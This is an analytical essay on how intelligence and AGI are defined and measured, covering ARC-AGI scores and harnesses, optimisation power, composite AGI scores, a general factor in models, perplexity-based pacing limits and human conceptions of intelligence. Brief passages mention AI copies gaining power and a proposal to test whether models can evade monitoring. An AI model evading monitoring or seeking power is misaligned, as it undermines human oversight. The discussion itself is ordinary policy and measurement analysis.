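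Computing power still helped. The winners of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best score was 53.5%, helped by programs that continued training during the test. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The designers tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve them all. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., May 2025) reported a score of 3% for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The best contest entry that year scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the winning entry a year later scored 91.25%.

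Practice probably helped too. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both sets, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC.

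ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a few possible actions and receives no instructions. It has to find out by experiment how the game works and even what counts as winning, although the designers have of course already decided that. Completing a level is not enough for full marks, because the score depends on how many actions people needed when they first played it:

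credit for a level = (human actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system gets only 25% of the credit if it takes 60 actions where people took 30. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels count for more, and there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official evaluations, and 55 private games for the competition. Human testers could solve every game, but the most capable models available scored below 1% at launch.

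Scores then rose within months, but they depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can carry over between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in September with the standard harness, which lets a model keep notes of its choice. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November results for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and gives the figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

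| System | Date in 2026 | Test setup | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | March | ARC Prize's | under 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | ARC Prize's standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Standard | 79% |
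| Tufa Labs, contest winner | December | Offline competition | 72.56% |

The gap of about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra raises the question of what the test measures. OpenAI had explained a similar gap in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did three times as well once it could retain its earlier reasoning and use compaction, which condenses a long record so the model can keep working from it. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with these settings.

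Constantin's headline credits the harness rather than the model, which seems only half right. Memory software that contains nothing about the games cannot win one by itself. It lets a model use what the model has already worked out, and a person who kept forgetting the last ten minutes would play badly too. But the model and the software achieved the higher score together. Chollet's definition applies to a whole system, so its efficiency has no definite value until someone decides what the system includes. The standard setup is better for comparing models on equal terms, and the adapted one is better for finding out what a model can do when its developer sets it up well. The gap between the scores would be "bought" skill in Chollet's sense only if the adapted setup contained knowledge about games of this kind.

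The score may also depend on perception, although the designers meant the games to test reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, governs performance. If so, some of the gap between people and models came from the difficulty of seeing a picture in a grid of numbers.

The score also leaves out computing power, because it counts moves in the game and sets no limit on how long a model can reason between them. People finish most games in a few minutes. GPT-6 Astra's standard run cost $26,000, or about $470 per game if it played each of the 55 semi-private games once. Contest entries, by contrast, had to run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. By Wang's standard, Tufa Labs' 72.56% may therefore be more impressive than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, although the two systems played different games.

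The rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months still shows progress, because blind trial and error scores almost nothing on this test. AI systems can now learn unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people. It is harder to know how much of the rise came from better learning rather than from training on the public games and imitations of them.

### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took a different approach that doesn't require a set of test tasks. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts from all the outcomes that could have happened and ranks them by the agent's own preferences. He then asks what fraction of them are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The smaller the fraction, the greater the agent's optimisation power:

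optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

Reaching the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Reaching the best one in a million counts as about 20 bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the second-best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits, since two of the eight are at least as good. The measure can compare agents that want different things because it depends on how rare a result is, not on how much anyone values it.

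By itself, this measure favours brute force. A program that tries every option always finds the best one, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* pointed out that exhaustive search usually scores highest. Evolution also scores very well, because it produced butterflies, which no engineer can build. But it needed billions of years and a planet of organisms, and human engineers are catching up with far fewer resources. Yudkowsky therefore divides optimisation power by the resources used and defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains.

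The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky largely conceded the point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. A comparison with blind guessing supports this. If each guess took one operation, guessing would need about 1.1 trillion operations to find a 40-bit result, so the first mind does hardly better than chance. Guessing an 80-bit result would take about 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind used. Yudkowsky called the division handwaving and accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind outranks another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds cannot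 be ranked.

Rarity also differs from difficulty. Another commenter compared two tasks that each require outputting 10 million binary digits. In one, the digits must all be the same, and in the other, they must form a music file that sounds nice. Only two outputs satisfy the first task, so success counts for 9,999,999 bits. Far more outputs satisfy the second, so a good song counts for less, although writing one takes much more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people immediately see a short program that does it, and that someone trying outputs at random would find it harder than the song. He is right, but this means that the number of bits does not measure how much thought a result required.

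### Intelligence and power

Dividing optimisation power by computing time does not remove every advantage. Hanson asked how Yudkowsky's measure differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. In one comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He now has more optimisation power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Another comment describes the opposite case, a brilliant AI that would achieve nothing because it has no means of affecting the world.

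The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel turned this into a general objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, May 2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and someone replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel agreed that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Restricting the word to abstract reasoning avoids this result, but then intelligence has little to do with power, since people who excel at abstract reasoning, such as physicists, do not run the world.

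Patel thinks that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain gained an empire partly because it had many people like him. A person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, but he doubts that training AI on tasks such as coding does much to make it powerful. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than one AI to outwit the world.

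Defenders of the functional definition can answer the Stalin example by separating the agent from its environment. In Legg and Hutter's framework, Stalin's police and party belong to the environment. His universal intelligence depends on how his way of choosing actions would perform across all computable environments, almost none of which contain those institutions. His career shows only how he performed once, in one environment. His later office cannot explain his rise from a poor family, but many ambitious people made similar attempts, and luck helped decide which of them succeeded. This reply defends the formula, but it is less helpful to anyone who judges intelligence by track record, as people usually have to.

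One can also accept part of Patel's conclusion. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "intelligence" to mean predicting events and steering them towards some destination, and warns readers not to think of "book smarts". In this sense, reading people and building alliances are forms of intelligence, and Stalin may have been better at them than most physicists. That sounds less absurd than calling him the most intelligent person ever, but it gives no reason to call the village idiot intelligent, since the idiot's advantage is a password.

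A commenter on Patel's essay disputes its practical conclusion, arguing that people need authority because the abilities a large project requires are spread over many individuals with different aims. An AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies that share a goal, and could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's. The copies might then manage without the authority that a human leader needs. This is a good reason not to infer the limits of AI from the careers of individual geniuses. Still, the copies would have to get computers, money and access to equipment from somebody.

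The objection therefore rules out treating achievement as a direct measure of intelligence, but it doesn't make power less important. To estimate what a system might do to the world, we need to know its optimisation power with its resources included. As Yudkowsky argues in *Optimization*, if a machine wiped out humanity, it would be no comfort that people had refused to call it really intelligent.

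### Speed of adaptation in place of generality

Chollet and Yudkowsky kept the idea that intelligence covers many domains and added efficiency. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues proposed giving up generality as the goal. They define a system as having superhuman adaptable intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. The metric is how quickly the system acquires new skills.

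Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that even humans do not have general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computer programs beat him easily. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and seem good only because they compare themselves with one another. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this argument confuses general with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right, since Hassabis and Musk are describing a brain without resource limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing one that has them.

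The proposal also rests on an argument for specialisation. A system with limited resources will do better at a task if it does not also have to spread them over unrelated tasks, so the researchers conclude that different AI systems should handle protein folding and laundry. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is weak support because real problems have much in common. Their better evidence is that training a model on conflicting tasks can make it worse at each. They acknowledge that training on related tasks can make it better at each.

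They say that their definition is closest to Chollet's but reject his use of human performance as the benchmark, because machines can surpass people without imitating them. They also leave out his correction for priors and experience, which seems a mistake. A system that has already practised on similar tasks will adapt faster, so developers can use training to increase its speed of adaptation, just as they can use it to increase skill. Speed also depends on whether it is measured in examples or computing, since a system may need very few examples but an enormous amount of computing, as the cost of GPT-6 Astra's run suggests.

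This definition also depends on what counts as "useful". Goldfeder and colleagues require tasks outside the human range to have utility, so that a system gets no credit for mastering endless pointless ones. They do not define utility, but they mention economic value and agreement within society as possible standards and leave the choice to others. The choice matters because a system that adapts quickly to whatever earns money could rank high by the first standard and low by the second.

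## Choosing the tasks and their weights

Anyone who wants to score general intelligence has to decide which tasks to test and how to combine the results into one score. Universal intelligence includes every computable environment, but its weights depend on the choice of reference machine, and nobody can calculate the score. A test that people can run needs a finite list of tasks. The choice of tasks and the rule for combining results both depend partly on what the tester thinks is important, and changing either can reverse the ranking of two systems.

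Suppose a test covers ten abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. System A scores 90 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth, while System B scores 70 on all ten. The tester could take the ordinary average or the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the abilities | 90 each | 70 each |
| The tenth ability | 0 | 70 |
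| Ordinary average | 81 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 70 |

System A wins on the ordinary average because its high scores on the other abilities make up for the zero. Its geometric mean is 0 because a single zero makes the whole product zero. The choice of abilities matters as much as the choice of averaging rule. If the tester had split the tenth ability into three and A had scored 0 on all three, A's average would have been 67.5, and B would have won under both rules. If the tester had left the tenth ability out, A would have won under both.

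Which rule is better depends on the purpose. A hospital that could give the tenth job to someone else would probably prefer A, while an expedition with room for only one system would prefer B.

### An AGI score based on human abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks. To make the idea measurable, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading model of human intelligence among psychologists who design tests. The theory arranges abilities in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

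Using an established theory protects testers from the suspicion that they picked tasks to suit a particular system, but Hendrycks and colleagues still had to choose which abilities to include and how to count them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a standard list of 16 broad abilities, which includes smell, touch and control of movement. The AGI test leaves out these three because it is meant for AI without a body. The standard list also treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, but the AGI test counts them as two of its ten, each worth 10%. Long-term memory therefore makes up a fifth of the score. If the two were counted as one ability, it would make up a ninth, with equal weights.

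On this test, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 58%. GPT-5 got zero for storing long-term memories, but its scores for other abilities made up for that in the ordinary average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with such a gap isn't general. His combined score is the average of a range of means, from the ordinary average through the geometric mean to the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more. System A would get about 34 on this measure, and System B would still get 70.

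| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 24 |

One of GPT-5's scores is 0, which would make its geometric mean 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Using 1% of full marks would have given nearly 40, and using a trillionth would have given about 4. Nothing about GPT-5 determines which replacement value is correct. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest ability. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 would add 3 points to its ordinary average but raise its geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

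Fourati argues that strict averaging suits intelligence because abilities depend on one another. For example, poor working memory limits how well people reason. He also points out that, compared with the ordinary averages, his scores are closer to the same models' results on hard reasoning tests, such as the 10–18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. The first argument is reasonable, but the second is weak because there is no reason a percentage of puzzles solved should equal a percentage of human ability.

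A blind mathematician who scored 90 on everything except visual processing would have the same profile as System A, and so would score zero for general intelligence under the geometric mean. Hendrycks and colleagues also published the ten separate scores, which are more informative than any of the averages because readers can decide which gaps matter.

### Looking for the weights in the data

Psychologists can choose weights without deciding which abilities matter. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He explained this by a common factor, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. Researchers estimate *g* by finding the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people, typically 40–60% of it. Different sets of tests produce almost the same *g*, with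 correlations above 0.95, so the exact choice of tests makes little difference for people.

Researchers disagree about what *g* is. All the tests might draw on a single capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. But test scores would correlate in the same way if each test used many small mental processes and different tests shared some of them, or if abilities helped one another develop during childhood. So *g* can be a reliable summary of test results even if no single capacity causes them.

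If AI systems had an equally stable general factor, disputes about the list of tasks would matter much less. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for one by treating language models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. He collected results on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, every pair was positively correlated. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people. Some of this reflects progress, since newer models tend to be better at everything. After Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time, the figure was 77%.

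The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from comparing periods, using four benchmarks:

| Models released | Number of models | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with models that reason at length before answering, and Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that models are specialising. The evidence for this is weak. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor, and when he adds the models one at a time instead of splitting them into periods, the first factor stays above 90% on these four benchmarks.

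Krakauer also finds that once he removes the general factor from the five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialisation hidden beneath general ability. But the average would be about −0.25 for any five tests that contribute almost equally to the factor, because a model that is above its expected level on some must be below it on others. It is more informative that scores in advanced mathematics and science still rise and fall together, as do scores in basic arithmetic and coding.

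Even a strong general factor would not settle which weights to use. Krakauer's benchmarks consist of written questions and programming tasks, so they cannot show whether a model that reasons well also sees, hears or remembers well. The method also weights a test by how closely it correlates with the other tests, regardless of how much the ability matters. Skill at calming a frightened child would get almost no weight if it were unrelated to the other scores.

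### One capacity or many

The disagreement about *g* has a counterpart in AI. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish two views that researchers often hold without stating them. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists think there are many capacities, each suited to a particular context, with no common scale. When larger models do better on many tests, realists may see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists may see developers getting better at those particular tests.

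Desert ants show why the dispute is hard to resolve. An ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This works well on featureless ground but would fail in a forest, where an animal needs to steer by landmarks. Pluralists conclude that no method of navigation is best everywhere. Realists reply that ants and humans use different methods to solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in a human observer's description of both animals.

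Oldenburg and colleagues describe a serious difficulty with pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligence, then almost every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists could compare systems by other properties, such as danger to others or efficiency in their own setting. But this may bring the old concept back, because explaining why one system is more dangerous than another would often require mentioning how well it achieves goals in unfamiliar situations.

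Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept a functional definition much like Legg and Hutter's, but argue that the ability to achieve goals varies in too many ways to fit into one number. Someone could list every type of task, give each a weight and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible model could give a very different result. Using human performance as the standard doesn't help much, because it favours the tasks that humans are good at. People learn languages easily, for instance, but have small working memories and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

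Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence, a mixture of superhuman ability and surprising failure that no human has. If they are right, an elementary mistake does not show that a system lacks great ability elsewhere, and a high score on an IQ test does not show that it has broad ability. Such tests may predict other abilities in people, but that does not mean they do so in AI.

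Their argument leaves many comparisons intact. A system that does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, will score higher whatever positive weights the tester uses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. The weights matter most when each system does better than the other on some tasks, as with Systems A and B. People also most want a single score in these cases.

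### Economic value as the standard

Some definitions of AGI use economic value to determine which tasks count. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This avoids having to list mental abilities, but it makes a task's importance depend on what people pay for. A nursery worker's paid care for children counts, but it is unclear whether a parent's unpaid care for the same children does. The weights also change with prices. If AI made translation almost free, translation would presumably become a smaller part of economically valuable work, even though it would be no easier for a human. The word "most" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the number of jobs, the hours worked or the wages paid.

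Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that definitions of AGI often present such choices as technical when they are social and political. They want a wider range of people to help decide what future AI should be able to do. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave argues that long before computers existed, people used claims about intelligence to justify the power of men over women and of colonisers over the people they ruled. Intelligence testing gave such claims a scientific appearance. In France, Alfred Binet designed his test to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. Lewis Terman, who adapted it for the United States, supported eugenics and thought test scores could help decide who should have children.

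This history doesn't show that intelligence tests measure nothing or that OpenAI's definition is bad. A definition arguably need only suit its stated purpose. Someone forecasting unemployment should care about paid work, just as someone designing a hearing test can ignore eyesight. By this standard, the economic definition is useful for some questions and the psychological one for others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes a similar approach, scoring families of AGI definitions against a set of criteria. It rates the psychological family highly for building on a century of test construction and for specifying whom the machine has to match. It gives only partial credit on another criterion because the definition does not specify whether an AI that performs well only when prompted is good enough.

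The reply works only if people remember the definition's purpose. Binet's test was reasonable for deciding which children needed help, but Terman's use of it required much stronger assumptions about what the scores meant. People could similarly misuse a definition designed to track paid work if they took "general intelligence" literally and concluded that unpaid work requires no intelligence.

### A proposal to limit AI by perplexity

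In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a metric that needs no list of abilities. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text, in a stage of training called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and lower is better. A model that always gave a probability of one in four to the piece that came next would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the pretraining loss.

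Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. He wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. They would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for common limits in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

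Prediction is an attractive general metric because a model that predicts proofs, programs and conversations well must have picked up many abilities, but somebody still has to choose the text it is tested on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) notes that OpenAI measured the loss of its 13 models on code from its own codebase. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This is striking evidence of faster progress at predicting that kind of code, and weaker evidence about anything else.

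Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models:

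| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much improvement such a limit would miss. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best models. Ivanov doubts that we can assume the same of the leading companies' models, but if it is true of them, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

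Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. He argued that developers could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model is just as capable, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. Developers normally want their models to predict well, but a developer facing such a limit would want them to look bad at prediction. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. They might also struggle to decide what counts as gaming if a company had a legitimate reason to change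 its training method.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because it would slow development somewhat and companies could add other restrictions later. Pachocki had also proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan's objections are therefore strong against a limit based only on loss, but weaker against using loss as one of several measures.

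Kaplan would add tests of whether models can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and a score for capability after all training is complete. For that score he suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose method was also used for the scores in the table. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model does not have to be run on every benchmark. Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones.

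The index covers the reinforcement learning that perplexity misses, but somebody must again choose the tasks and combine the results. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, uses its scores to calculate how fast AI improves each year and to project the trend. But *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that benchmark scores may only rank models, without showing how far apart they are. If so, Kaplan's figures show that o3 is more capable than GPT-4o, but the 22-point gap does not measure how much more capable. Companies could still agree to stop at a score of 150, but they would first have to agree on which benchmarks to include, and they could not assume that the step from 149 to 150 was small.

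## Understanding, experience and social life in human conceptions of intelligence

AI researchers and companies choose the tasks in their benchmarks, but psychologists have asked members of the public what they mean by intelligence. The answers often include respect for other people and a willingness to admit mistakes. Some philosophers and religious thinkers argue that no set of results is enough for intelligence, which they think also requires understanding, a body or a life among other people.

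### What people mean by the word

In 1981, the psychologist Robert Sternberg and three colleagues published an influential study of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980), a technical report with the same title as the study, describes three experiments. The researchers first asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence or unintelligence. Experts and laypeople then rated the behaviours. In the last experiment, laypeople judged the intelligence of fictitious people from written descriptions. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Who is brightest -- and sometimes best?* (1982), 140 experts and 186 laypeople took part.

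The raters considered how well each behaviour fitted an ideally intelligent person and how important it was for defining intelligence. The researchers then looked for groups of behaviours that people tended to rate alike. Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, gives three groups for laypeople and says that the experts' were similar:

| Group | Examples |
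|---|---|
| Practical problem-solving | Reasons logically and well, sees all aspects of a problem |
| Verbal ability | Speaks clearly and articulately, converses well |
| Social competence | Accepts others for what they are, admits mistakes, shows interest in the world at large |

The third group, social competence, is surprising because accepting other people is not obviously a mental ability. Asking about an ideal person may have encouraged this result, since someone might describe the ideal surgeon as kind without thinking that kindness is part of surgical skill. But the raters also considered what defines intelligence, and they seemed to use all three groups when judging themselves and others, so they probably saw social competence as part of intelligence.

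Studies elsewhere have found different emphases. Sternberg (2002), in *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World*, reports that Taiwanese conceptions included a cognitive factor alongside competence with other people, self-understanding, intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement. In *Perspectives on early childhood development in China* (2024), people asked to describe an intelligent child under seven mentioned emotional intelligence most often. In *Global minds* (2026), caregivers at every site mentioned communication, and those in Brazil and Ghana also emphasised independence. One Brazilian mother called her daughter clever because she bathes and eats without help. Questions about small children may lead people to describe healthy development in general. But participants in *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* (2023) treated knowledge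 as central to being intelligent and hardly mentioned creativity, so adults do not simply list everything they admire.

### Four Luo words

Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, studied a village in rural Kenya. They began with interviews so that they would not impose their own categories. Children, teachers and other adults then rated 86 local children on the qualities that had come up. Oppong (2020), in *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, gives the meanings of the four main words:

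| Word | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|
| *Rieko* | Knowledge, skill and competence; also the general word for intelligence |
| *Luoro* | Respect and care for others, obedience, diligence, readiness to share |
| *Paro* | The thinking needed to solve problems and to care for people |
| *Winjo* | The ability to take in what people say and what is going on |

Grigorenko and colleagues illustrated how the words relate with a story about a boy who realises that his grandmother and siblings have no food for the coming days. He burns charcoal, sells it in town at a good profit and brings all the money home. Noticing the problem shows *paro*, working out a solution shows *winjo*, and carrying it out shows *rieko*. The boy also shows *luoro*, because he does it for his family. If he had kept the money, he would have shown the same skill at making charcoal but much less *luoro*.

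The ratings reflected two underlying qualities, cognitive competence and social-emotional competence. Only cognitive competence correlated with scores on Western ability tests and with school results in English and mathematics. Of the four words, only *rieko* correlated with these measures. The tests therefore measured only part of what the villagers included in intelligence.

How much this proves depends partly on translation. Oppong says that African languages have no exact equivalent of "intelligence", so a sceptic could argue that the villagers were describing a good and capable child rather than an intelligent one. DhoLuo, the Luo language, may separate the two ideas differently from English. But Chewa speakers in Zambia include cooperative responsibility under their word for intelligence, and Ewe speakers in Togo include behaving well, which makes it less likely that the interviewers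 created the pattern. However, Oppong found only these three African studies that met his review's criteria, and he calls his own model preliminary.

The functional definition can account for many of these findings. Knowing what to say to a grieving friend is an ability that a tester could add to the list of tasks. Sternberg, who has spent much of his career arguing that IQ tests are too narrow, himself defines intelligence as the ability to achieve success in life by one's own standards and within one's own society. In another Kenyan study, his team tested 85 children's knowledge of herbal medicines, which children there used about once a week. Children who knew more about the medicines tended to score lower on vocabulary tests. The researchers suggested that families who expected their children to farm taught them local knowledge instead of encouraging schoolwork. This is a good argument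 for testing a wider range of tasks, which Legg and Hutter's definition already requires.

*Luoro* is harder to fit into the functional definition. A confidence trickster may read people very well and behave respectfully for months in order to rob them. He could outscore an honest neighbour on a test of social skill, but he has no respect for his victims. A tester could penalise the theft, but the test would then measure whether people's ends are acceptable as well as how effectively they pursue them. It would begin to measure something like practical wisdom, the ability to judge which ends are worth pursuing.

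Researchers don't have to change their definition to match popular usage, just as physicists don't have to change their definition of "work". But when a company announces that its system is more intelligent than a person, many people will hear a claim about judgement and social competence that the company has not tested.

### Block's lookup table

Someone might accept a functional list of skills, including social ones, and still think it matters how a system produces its results. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that seems to support this view. Its programmers would write out and store every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Whenever the interrogator typed something, the machine would find a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and print the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but it would only be searching a list.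 Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers worked out every reply in advance.

Nobody could build this machine. Even if an interrogator had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns could go in 10⁹⁰ different ways, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, since he is asking whether behaviour alone is enough for intelligence.

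Legg and Hutter call the example worrisome and admit that it applies to universal intelligence as well. Testing across many environments does not solve the problem, because the total reward in each environment is limited. A table that covers enough rounds can therefore collect nearly all the reward that any given agent would, and get almost the same score. They reply that they don't care, because a machine that can solve a huge range of problems has an amazing ability, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

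One can deny that the table is intelligent without mentioning consciousness. Choi's measure would rate it very low, as it does a large multiplication table. Chollet would count its entries as prior knowledge. Block's example is therefore a strong argument against judging intelligence by behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that an intelligent system must have experiences. The objection would not apply to a compact program that worked out its own replies.

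### Searle's Chinese room

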